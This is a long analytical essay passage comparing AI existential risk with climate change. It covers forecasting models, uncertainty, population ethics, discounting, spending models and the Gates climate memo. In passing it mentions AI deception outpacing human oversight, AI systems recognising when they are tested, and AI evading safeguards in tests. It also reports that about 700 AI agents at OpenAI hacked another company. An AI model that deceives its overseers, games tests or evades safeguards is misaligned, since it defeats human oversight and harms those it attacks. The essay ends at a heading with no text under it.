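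People offered Cowen several models. In one, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, much as Omar does to reach his 5%. The person who suggested it admitted that this kind of model did not seem to suit AI risk. One problem is that multiplying along a single route leaves out all the others. Another reader built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned with human wishes until their skill at deception overtakes human oversight, and then alignment falls rapidly. He sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was not actual evidence.

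Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a risk of about 1.6% by treating the probability of each step as uncertain over several orders of magnitude. But the result of such a model is sensitive to how it combines people's guesses, and readers of the paper argued over which average to use. If one person's estimate is 0.1% and another's is 10%, their simple average is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. There are no data on AI catastrophes to settle which average is better.

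So Cowen was wrong if he meant that nobody had written down a model, but right that nobody had *tested* one. Others replied that the demand was unreasonable. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the thread imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. The example shows that a threat can be real before anyone can model it, but not that anyone at the time would have had good reason to be 80% confident in it.

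Another commenter on that thread proposed modelling only how a self-improving system's output grows with the resources put into it, and offered $300 for an answer. That relationship is close to *r*, the returns to research effort, which Naam and Chan's group now estimate from data. Later data could therefore refute models of that part of the chain, though that part is far from the step at which anyone dies.

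Cowen's comparison with climate change needs the same care about steps, because the tested models cover warming but not the collapse of society. Anyone who rejects Omar's 5% because it comes from no tested model should therefore reject Lynas's and Ord's estimates for climate change too. Cowen has applied this standard fairly consistently. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes him telling a climate optimist to publish his view "using actual models" and see whether it survives peer review.

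A published model at least gives critics something to inspect. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, had a published model, which the blogger titotal criticised in detail in 2025. The model gave about 40% probability to a growth curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years, however weak today's systems are. A simple curve with three parameters fitted the past equally well and gave drastically different predictions. Cowen, in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), said the episode vindicated his call for peer review and formal modelling. It supports his case for review, but it also shows that a formal model can make a guess look firmer than it is.

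More recently he has asked people who worry about AI for predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that such people mostly advised him to buy shares, including Nvidia's, and that the advice paid off. That is some evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, but hardly any evidence about extinction, which no investor could profit from predicting.

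### Inferring safety or danger from uncertainty

Cowen's other argument does not depend on models. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what would follow when the printing press or the fossil-fuel era began. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including an AI catastrophe. He concludes that we should go ahead with AI.

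Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he reduces it to the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tries three ways of repairing the argument and tests them on the example of an alien starship approaching Earth.

The *base rate* of such a catastrophe, meaning its frequency in similar past cases, depends on which cases we count as similar, so each side can choose a comparison that supports its view. Those who would start from a very low rate can point to a hundred major inventions that have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. Alexander argues that each time a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human one, the earlier one has died out, which suggests a rate near 100%.

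Counting possible outcomes is a poor way to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe gets a probability of 1% because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, someone could halve the estimated danger from a visiting starship just by imagining a hundred more harmless reasons for its visit. It is also a mistake to assume that a danger is zero until someone proves it, as some doctors did when they dismissed human-to-human transmission of the new coronavirus because nobody had yet studied it.

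These replies show that "it is unlikely" doesn't follow from "we don't know". They don't fully answer Cowen, because Alexander leaves out a step in Cowen's argument. Cowen imagines someone asking whether we would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that the era of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. This may be a good reason to doubt that slowing AI would make us safer (an effect credence), but it gives no reason for a low outcome credence.

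Cowen's historical examples may also be the wrong kind. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* notes that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down even if nobody can foresee how nuclear power will affect society. Someone who worries about a specific AI failure is making the same kind of prediction as the engineers, though so far with much less tested theory to support it.

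Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he claims that anyone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose we know nothing about whether AI will cause extinction, a lesser collapse or neither. We can't give each outcome 50%, because the probabilities would add up to 150%. The probability we give each one depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the objection he made to counting outcomes.

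Starting from a 50% credence in any unfamiliar danger would make almost every new technology look terrifying. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* shows how easily one can argue for unforeseen catastrophe, for example that video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children, or that universal literacy may already have condemned humanity to dwindle away. The same error is possible with climate change, since collapse is not likely just because damage models fail to rule it out. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called such disputes "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes zero risk and the other assumes danger, each until someone proves otherwise.

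### Are the estimates fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more carefully than Cowen does. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events, but argue that existing estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles losing control of a superhuman machine. Forecasters could also derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because physicists can infer the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones and calculate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has such a theory for technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement,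 and their judgements in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is little evidence that a forecaster estimates rare risks well. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. If the two forecast different sets of events, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher, even under the more sensitive of two standard scoring rules.

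That number is so high partly because the two forecasters don't answer the same questions. If they did, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the same rule, or roughly 1,000 if all of them were about events with true probabilities below 1%. So a habit of exaggerating rare risks can sometimes be detected, but the test needs many rare events on which to compare forecasters. Even then, it would not show that skill at predicting, say, bank failures carries over to human extinction.

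Their conclusion also rests on the political principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that "reasonable people can reject". They say such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Ruth and Omar are private donors and do not restrict anyone's freedom, so this principle does not apply to them, but the doubts about reliability do.

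Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. That objection largely fails, because the essay doesn't deny that people can have credences in unique events. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stated probabilities are useful because they let us track who predicts AI progress well and complement other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the point about accountability doesn't answer their objection to extinction forecasts.

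Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk assessment, made a better objection in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk if the uncertainty is so great. They reply in effect that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a view about what a government may do, and one can accept it without lowering one's credence in a catastrophe.

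### Correcting for flawed models

Suppose that someone does produce a model and that it gives a very low risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why readers should not simply adopt the figure. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its own argument is sound*. The argument may be unsound, and the catastrophe may happen in that case too. These two cases don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so we can add them. If X is the catastrophe:

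P(X) = P(X if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if unsound) × P(unsound)

Say a model puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, and we think there is a 5% chance that the model is unsound and a 2% risk of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

The resulting credence is about 1 in 900, eleven times the model's estimate. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

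A 5% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the 19th century when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. An error of modelling affected an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons of force instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The retracted *Nature* study contained smaller errors of modelling and calculation.

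Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety study of an American collider put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the reported risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a second team that lowered its upper limit on the risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 after an outside critic found problems. Correcting a flaw therefore does not always raise an estimate.

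For climate change, the correction applies to anyone who infers from small projected GDP losses that collapse is almost impossible. In the worked example, the risk of collapse is 2% if the damage models are unsound. Lowering that figure to 0.1% reduces the total risk to about 1 in 7,000, and raising it to 10% increases the total to about 1 in 200. The more we trust the models, the less this estimate matters, but no damage model can supply it, because it describes what happens when those models fail.

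For AI, the correction brings Ruth's and Omar's estimates closer together. If Ruth grants a 10% chance that her reasoning is unsound, and a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, her 0.04% becomes 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.54%. This is well above the break-even point of 0.045%, so her outcome credence is no longer enough on its own to rank the AI programme lower. If Omar grants a 40% chance that his reasoning is unsound, and a 0.5% risk in that case, his 5% falls to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 3.2%. Their estimates then differ by a factor of six, down from 125. Hattiangadi and colleagues, who call the probability of doom "minuscule", must likewise allow for the chance that their argument about AGI is mistaken.

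Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is, so any corrected figure is a guess. They are right, and Ruth could have kept her credence low by guessing differently. But keeping the original figure is also a guess, that the model can't be wrong or that the risk would be the same if it were. Several independent arguments against a catastrophe can reduce the problem, because it could happen only if all of them failed. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and separately that stable ones would already have destroyed stars we can still see.

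Ord and his co-authors also consider the objection that their argument might make us afraid even to drop a pencil, since we can never rule out disaster. They answer that with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Warming and AI both come with proposed mechanisms, so we can't dismiss them this way.

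### One rational credence or several

Suppose that Ruth and Omar have now read the same studies, allowed for the same biases and corrected for flawed models, and still differ. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them must be making a mistake. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence justifies only one credence in any claim, while *permissivism* is the view that it sometimes justifies several.

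The main case for permissivism is that evidence changes a credence but doesn't determine the one we start with. Suppose one person starts with a 1% credence that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts with 20%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. They should move to about 3% and 43%, so they remain far apart even though both have responded correctly. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would move to about 91% and 99.6%, and their starting points would hardly matter. This may be why reasonable people seldom differ much on whether humans are warming the planet but differ greatly on whether climate change or AI will end in collapse.

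A defender of uniqueness will answer that the starting points need justification too, and that at most one of 1% and 20% is justified. That demand is reasonable, but nobody has found an agreed way to work out the right starting point for an unprecedented event, as the dispute over base rates showed.

Real disagreements about AI often go back to such starting points. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial rewards for persuading others, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview. In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a former believer describes giving up his worry about AI after about a decade because the physicist David Deutsch had convinced him of a different theory of knowledge. We would expect cases like these if permissivism were true, but also if one side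 were reasoning badly about worldviews, so they don't settle the question.

The credence explanation is compatible with either view, because it requires only that people's credences differ, not that anyone is mistaken. The views differ on how Ruth and Omar should respond to their disagreement. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and Omar should become less sure of his 3.2% unless he has an independent reason to think the mistake is Ruth's. If permissivism is true, he can keep his figure and regard hers as rational too. He could still think her thousand dollars would have done more good elsewhere, but to change her mind he would need new evidence or an argument about her starting assumptions.

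## Why equal credences can still give different priorities

Suppose that after seeing new evidence, Ruth and Omar both give an AI catastrophe a 5% probability. They also agree that the climate programme has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good, and both choose by expected value. They may still rank the programmes differently, because they can disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how much of the risk the AI programme would remove, and how much it matters when the benefits arrive. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

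| Change to the standing example | AI programme | Climate programme | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 90 | AI |
| A catastrophe costs 50,000 units instead of 200,000 | 50 | 90 | Climate |
| The AI programme cuts the risk by 0.025 points instead of 0.1 | 50 | 90 | Climate |
| Both discount by 2% a year, with the AI loss in 10 years and the climate benefit in 40 | 164 | 41 | AI |

### Whose losses count

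Omar's 200,000 units might consist of 50,000 for the people alive when the catastrophe happens and 150,000 for the people who would have lived afterwards. Ruth gets 50,000 if she leaves out the later generations. Their disagreement is then about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to value lives that may never exist. Omar holds something like the *total view*, on which every good life makes the world better, whoever lives it. Ruth is closer to a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On her view, people who are never born lose nothing, but extinction would still be appalling because everyone alive would die.

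Both views have consequences that many people reject. The total view implies that a large enough number of extra happy people could justify making existing people worse off. A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining how climate change harms people in the distant future, because of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A major climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two different people exist. If governments let the planet warm, a better policy would not have made the people of 2200 better off, because under that policy they would never have been born.

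If Ruth leaves out future generations when she assesses AI, she must therefore also leave them out when she assesses climate change. If half of the climate programme's 100 units would go to people not yet born, excluding them lowers its expected value to 45, below the AI programme's 50. Her ranking is more likely to hold if the climate programme does most of its good soon, for instance by protecting today's farmers from drought.

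She also doesn't need to ignore future people completely. The AI programme ranks below climate once the loss is below 90,000 units, so she could give future people's losses about a quarter of the weight she gives everyone else's and still rank climate first.

### When the benefits arrive

Discounting at 2% a year means dividing a benefit by 1.02 for every year of delay. The AI programme's 200 units become 200 ÷ 1.02¹⁰, or about 164, and the climate programme's 90 become 90 ÷ 1.02⁴⁰, or about 41. Discounting favours AI here only because the AI loss would come sooner. If the climate programme delivered its benefits immediately, climate would rank first at a 2% rate if the AI loss was more than about 40 years away, and at a 5% rate if it was 17 years away.

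The discount rate, unlike the date of a catastrophe, is not something to forecast. Economists discount *money* partly because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That reason doesn't apply to the example, where a unit is a fixed amount of good. That leaves *pure time preference*, which means giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later.

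In *Averting Catastrophes*, an economic model of which disasters a society should pay to prevent, Martin and Pindyck (2015) note that research in macroeconomics and finance suggests a time preference of about 2 to 5% a year. They also note that some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue on ethical grounds that it should be zero. Evidence about how impatient people are can't settle this disagreement, because Stern's claim is about how people *should* treat later generations. Martin and Pindyck therefore treat the rate as a choice for policymakers.

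A high rate of time preference also has much the same effect as leaving out future generations. We calculated the 164 units by dating the whole loss to year 10, but most of that loss consists of lives that people would have lived much later. If we date the future generations' 150,000 units a century from now, the AI programme's value falls to about 62 units. Omar can't easily combine a 2% time preference with great concern for the distant future.

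### Does anyone know what to do?

With the probability at 5% and the loss at 200,000 units, the AI programme has to cut the risk by more than 0.045 points to beat the climate programme. Omar expects it to cut the risk by 0.1 points, and Ruth by 0.025. Ruth could expect this little and still think the work will probably help. She might give it a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points, a 30% chance of doing nothing, and a 15% chance of raising the risk by 0.2 points, perhaps because it helps companies sell AI systems before they are safe. Her expected reduction is then 0.055 − 0.03, or 0.025 points.

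Climate donors have an advantage here because scientists know that lower emissions mean less warming, and roughly how much less. There is also some evidence that effort can reduce emissions. Bill Gates, who funds both clean energy and health programmes in poor countries, points out in *Three tough truths about climate* (2025) that the International Energy Agency once expected the world to emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, but ten years later had lowered its forecast to 30 billion. He credits cheaper solar and wind power, batteries and electric vehicles. The lower forecast doesn't show how much difference any one funder made.

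Someone can also know that emissions must fall without knowing which donation would reduce them. Gates describes a poor country whose government banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions, after which harvests collapsed and food prices soared. He also argues that shareholders who pressed development banks to stop financing fossil fuels had almost no effect on global emissions but made it harder for poor countries to get cheap loans for power plants. The 90% chance of success in the example would be generous for many real climate projects.

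AI safety has no unit of progress like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Researchers can test whether a method makes an AI system behave better, but systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and nobody knows how much an improvement in behaviour today reduces the chance of a catastrophe years later. Ruth and Omar could agree about all of this and still choose different figures for that reduction, and there is good reason to distrust both figures.

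### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has shown how much depends on the effect of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Money might not remove the whole risk, however, so he models how much it would remove. His formula can be written as:

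remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and n is society's spending in years of GDP. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate.

In his main case, Jones assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now and sets both φ and ξ to one half. He values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, discounts at about 1% a year, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction.

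The best amount to spend changes greatly even if the 1% risk stays fixed. If money could remove only 20% of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9% of GDP. If it could remove only 10%, or if a year's GDP would eliminate only 10% of the removable part, society should spend nothing. Two people who agree about the probability of extinction could therefore use the same model and disagree about whether to fund a very large programme or none. More effective spending can also lower the best amount, which falls to 12.5% when ξ rises from 50% to 80%, because less money is enough.

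Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and the other uncertain inputs from similarly wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs, and was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. These results depend on the ranges he chose, and he had no measurements of how effective the spending would be. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact right number.

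He also compares his results with the response to COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison makes large sums look less strange, but he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Jones's results do count against the common assumption that only people who care about the distant future have reason to spend heavily on AI risk. The main figure is already large, at 15.8%, without counting any future generations. Adding one as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%. Ruth can accept this and still put climate first, because Jones compares spending on AI risk with ordinary consumption, while she is comparing it with another way of doing good.

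### How much money each problem already has

In Jones's main case, spending one year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, and spending a second removes half of what is left. So the more other people have already spent, the less good an extra dollar does. If climate work has similar diminishing returns, the size of each field's budget affects the ranking.

The world spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather said in the panel discussion *The Bill Gates Memo* (Covering Climate Now, 2025). There is no comparably good figure for AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, claims that the field gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should. The post takes its target from Jones, so it also depends on his assumptions about effectiveness.

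Even if AI safety has far less money, it isn't necessarily the better use of a donation. A field may be small because nobody has found much worth paying for. According to Hausfather, most of the $2 trillion went to building and buying clean energy in middle-income countries, so the total is weak evidence of how well funded other climate work is, such as research on clean cement. A donor may find neglected work within a very well-funded field.

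People who agree about the science can also set different priorities because they disagree about how neglected a cause is. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think the AI programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points if nobody else paid for it. Ruth expects a large foundation to fund the programme's best projects anyway, so she thinks her thousand dollars would pay for only the weaker ones and cut the risk by 0.025 points. Her prediction is enough to reverse the ranking.

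### What polluters owe

Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist on the panel, said she entered the field partly because climate change is "so profoundly unfair". It does the most harm to poor people who have done the least to cause it. An expected-value calculation leaves out this unfairness because it counts a unit of good the same whether donors are helping strangers or repairing damage they helped cause.

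Most people don't treat those cases alike. If Ruth breaks a neighbour's window, she should pay for a new one even if a charity could do more good with the money. She may see her share of past emissions the same way. She could then agree with Omar about every probability and value, accept that his programme has the higher expected value, and still give to the climate programme because she thinks she owes it to the people her emissions have harmed.

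Omar can't capture this duty in the calculation by counting every unrepaired wrong as an extra bad outcome. Ruth would then have to leave her neighbour's window broken whenever the same money could get two other people's windows repaired by whoever broke them, but her duty is to repair the damage she did herself. So even version (c) of the credence explanation doesn't cover this disagreement, because it limits values to how good or bad outcomes are.

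The duty is a weaker argument for cutting emissions in particular. If Ruth owes something to a farmer who has lost her crops to drought, the farmer might prefer better seeds or a vaccine to a slightly cooler climate in 40 years. Similar duties may apply to AI, since people who build and profit from risky AI systems expose others to a danger they never agreed to. An engineer at an AI company might therefore have a reason, which Ruth lacks, to fund safety work.

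### If powerful AI comes first

So far we have treated the two programmes as independent. But some people think that long-term climate work has little value because powerful AI will arrive before the worst warming and either solve the problem or cause a worse catastrophe.

For anyone with Omar's credence, the chance of such a catastrophe adds very little to the argument. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe can reduce the climate programme's expected value by at most 5%, from 90 to 85.5. The argument therefore depends on AI *solving* the climate problem. If Ruth values the AI programme at 50 units, she would rank AI first only if she thought it had a more than 44% chance of making the climate programme redundant.

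Ruth and Omar might agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about how much it would help with climate change. Omar may expect automated factories to build thousands of carbon-removal plants. Ruth may accept that AI could design the plants but doubt that governments would agree on who should pay for them and where to put them. Removing the carbon later also wouldn't undo the deaths that heatwaves and floods had already caused.

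Slow AI progress also remains possible. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. Climate work matters most if they haven't by then. This is a good reason not to abandon it, but it doesn't show that climate should come first, because a climate programme that matters in only half of possible futures has lost half its expected value.

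The interaction has clearer consequences for *which* climate work to fund. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate researchers, discusses how rapid AI progress should affect the balance between near-term and long-term research, but recommends no single answer. If AI might make later benefits irrelevant, earlier ones become relatively more valuable. Air pollution from fossil fuels already kills millions of people prematurely, so replacing those fuels saves lives long before it changes the temperature much.

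Climate work might also reduce the risk from AI. Severe warming could worsen relations between great powers, and governments that fear each other may take more risks with AI. But the climate programme trails by 110 units in the original example, and it would have to cut the AI risk by 0.055 points to close that gap. That is more than half the reduction Omar expects from a programme designed to reduce AI risk, so it seems unlikely.

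### Why large policies can't be judged one at a time

Decisions about which catastrophes to prevent also interact when a whole society is paying. Martin and Pindyck show that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth the cost on its own, preventing them all may be a mistake.

In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit now and would consume 1 unit later, but each of two certain catastrophes would halve later consumption. Preventing either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so losses hurt more the poorer people are. The three options compare as follows:

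- Prevent neither: −1/1 − 1/0.25 = −5
- Prevent one: −1/0.65 − 1/(0.65 × 0.5) = −4.62
- Prevent both: −1/0.65² − 1/0.65² = −4.73

It is best to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though they are identical and preventing either would be worth up to 40% of consumption. Paying to prevent the first makes people poorer today, so a second payment would hurt more. Preventing the first also makes them richer later, so the second catastrophe would hurt less.

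In one example, people should pay at most 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it is the only one they face. A second catastrophe raises this limit to 40%, because they expect it to make them poorer and so have more need of whatever they can protect. An unsolved AI risk can therefore make climate action more valuable, while a very expensive programme against AI risk makes climate action harder to afford. Dealing with the worst problem first and then considering the others can also be a mistake. In another example, the best policy is to prevent the two lesser catastrophes and leave the worst one alone.

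Martin and Pindyck then apply the full model to seven possible catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI is not on their 2015 list. They assume a roughly 20% chance of a climate catastrophe within 50 or 60 years, an average loss of 20% of consumption if it happens, and a permanent cost of 4% of consumption to prevent it.

The result depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them if η is 2, and a sixteenth as much if η is 4. With η at 2, society should prevent five of the catastrophes but not climate change or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Climate change becomes worth preventing at the higher η because very severe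 losses count for more, and the assumed climate catastrophe is rare but severe.

So two governments could agree on every probability, every cost and every physical loss, and still disagree about whether to prevent a climate catastrophe. This disagreement fits version (c) because η, although economists call it a measure of risk aversion, affects the decision here through the values of the outcomes. The authors call their numbers rough, and their model unrealistically treats a climate catastrophe as equally likely every year. These weaknesses affect the conclusion about climate change more than the general result, which the two-catastrophe example already proves.

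The result also matters for Jones's estimate. He considers AI risk almost in isolation, saying that other existential risks would change his figures little if they are small. But if a society gave up 15.8% of its consumption, each further dollar it gave up would reduce its welfare by about 41% more (with η at 2, which Jones also assumes). It therefore couldn't just add his budget to the best climate budget.

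Ruth and Omar don't have this problem, because a thousand dollars makes no noticeable difference to world consumption. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for such small decisions, as long as there aren't too many of them.

### The Gates memo

In October 2025, people who largely agreed about future warming disagreed about how much priority it should get. The dispute followed Bill Gates's essay *Three tough truths about climate*, published two weeks before COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil. The essay compared climate change with poverty and disease and mentioned AI mainly as a useful tool, but people who agree about the likelihood of harm from climate change and AI can disagree about priorities in the same way.

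Gates expected warming of 2 to 3°C by 2100 even if governments took only moderate action, which includes the 2.7°C of the business-as-usual scenario. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but would not end humanity. He expected poverty and disease to remain the biggest threats to most poor people, so he thought aid should go where it would help them most.

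To support his argument, Bill Gates cited estimates that extreme heat kills about 500,000 people a year, while health problems linked to poverty kill about 8 million. He also cited Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, which has spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little over $1,000 each. SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025) quotes him telling reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

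Hayhoe agreed with Gates about extinction, saying she had never seen a scientific paper that predicted it from climate change in this century or the next couple. She called his argument a straw man because climate scientists weren't claiming otherwise. They also agreed that every tenth of a degree matters. Their main disagreement was about how climate change relates to other problems. Hayhoe said Gates treated it as the last in a long line of buckets to fill, but that it is a hole in every bucket because it worsens hunger, disease and poverty. Daniel Swain, who was also on the panel, told Gizmodo much the same.

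Hausfather had more sympathy for Gates and described the recent cuts to foreign aid as a catastrophe. But he doubted that money taken from climate work would go to vaccines. He argued that the American government wouldn't send more aid abroad if it spent less on renewable energy. He allowed that some of the money spent on cutting emissions in the poorest countries might do more good if it went to adaptation or fighting disease.

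Both objections are mostly about effects. Hayhoe thought cutting emissions would do more for health than Gates allowed, and Hausfather thought cutting climate budgets would do less. The dispute is therefore evidence against version (a) of the credence explanation but fits version (b) well. The case is imperfect because people who agreed about temperature could still disagree about damage. Gates had said on television that innovation would be enough to avoid "super bad outcomes", whereas the climate scientist Kim Cobb thought catastrophic outcomes were already happening.

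Neither Gates's argument nor Hayhoe's is enough to rank the two problems. Even if climate change is a hole in every bucket, as Hayhoe argues, mending it could be so slow and expensive that a vaccine programme would save more lives per dollar. Gates wanted to deal with problems "in proportion to the suffering they cause", which concerns their size, but he also wanted to maximise impact per dollar, which concerns their priority. These two aims can lead to different budgets. Sammy Roth, the journalist who chaired the panel, noted that Gates had left out deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. Counting them would improve the case for clean energy even on Gates's own measure.

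Some climate researchers took Gates's side. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025) agreed with the memo that the risk is real but not existential and that global temperature is a poor target for policy. He and Hayhoe have both studied climate change for decades but drew opposite conclusions about what the summit should aim for.

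## How much evidence stands behind a credence

A credence of 5% looks the same whether it rests on thousands of observations or on a guess. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. Keynes also asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one with more evidence behind it, and he admitted that the question perplexed him. The question matters for Ruth and Omar because a credence about warming usually has far more evidence behind it than one about an AI catastrophe.

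### Equal credences, unequal evidence

*Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (Gärdenfors and Sahlin 1988, first published in 1982) describes Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well, and everything she knows suggests an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which. Her credence that a given player will win is 50% in all three matches, so anyone who chooses strictly by expected value must treat the three bets alike. Many people would still bet on the first match and refuse the same odds on the others.

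The same thing happens in choices that matter more. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) describes a doctor whose best guess is that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict each other. It doesn't seem unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second patient.

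Weight makes a clear difference when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 5% chance that a certain kind of AI system will evade its safeguards in a test. Ruth's evidence is equivalent to 5 evasions in 100 tests, and Omar's to half an evasion in 10. Statisticians can represent these two states with *Beta distributions*, which spread a person's credence over all the possible rates of evasion. Ruth's is Beta(5, 95) and Omar's is Beta(0.5, 9.5), where the first number counts evasions and the second counts clean tests. Then the system evades its safeguards in the next test:

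- Ruth moves from 5/100 to 6/101, or about 5.9%.
- Omar moves from 0.5/10 to 1.5/11, or about 13.6%.

Good results would also change Omar's credence more than Ruth's. Ten clean tests in a row would halve his original 5%, whereas Ruth would need a hundred to halve hers. Nobody can count extinctions the way they count tests, but smaller events can also provide evidence. When about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company in 2026, people whose credences rested on little evidence had reason to change them more than people who already had a lot of evidence.

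### The orthodox reply

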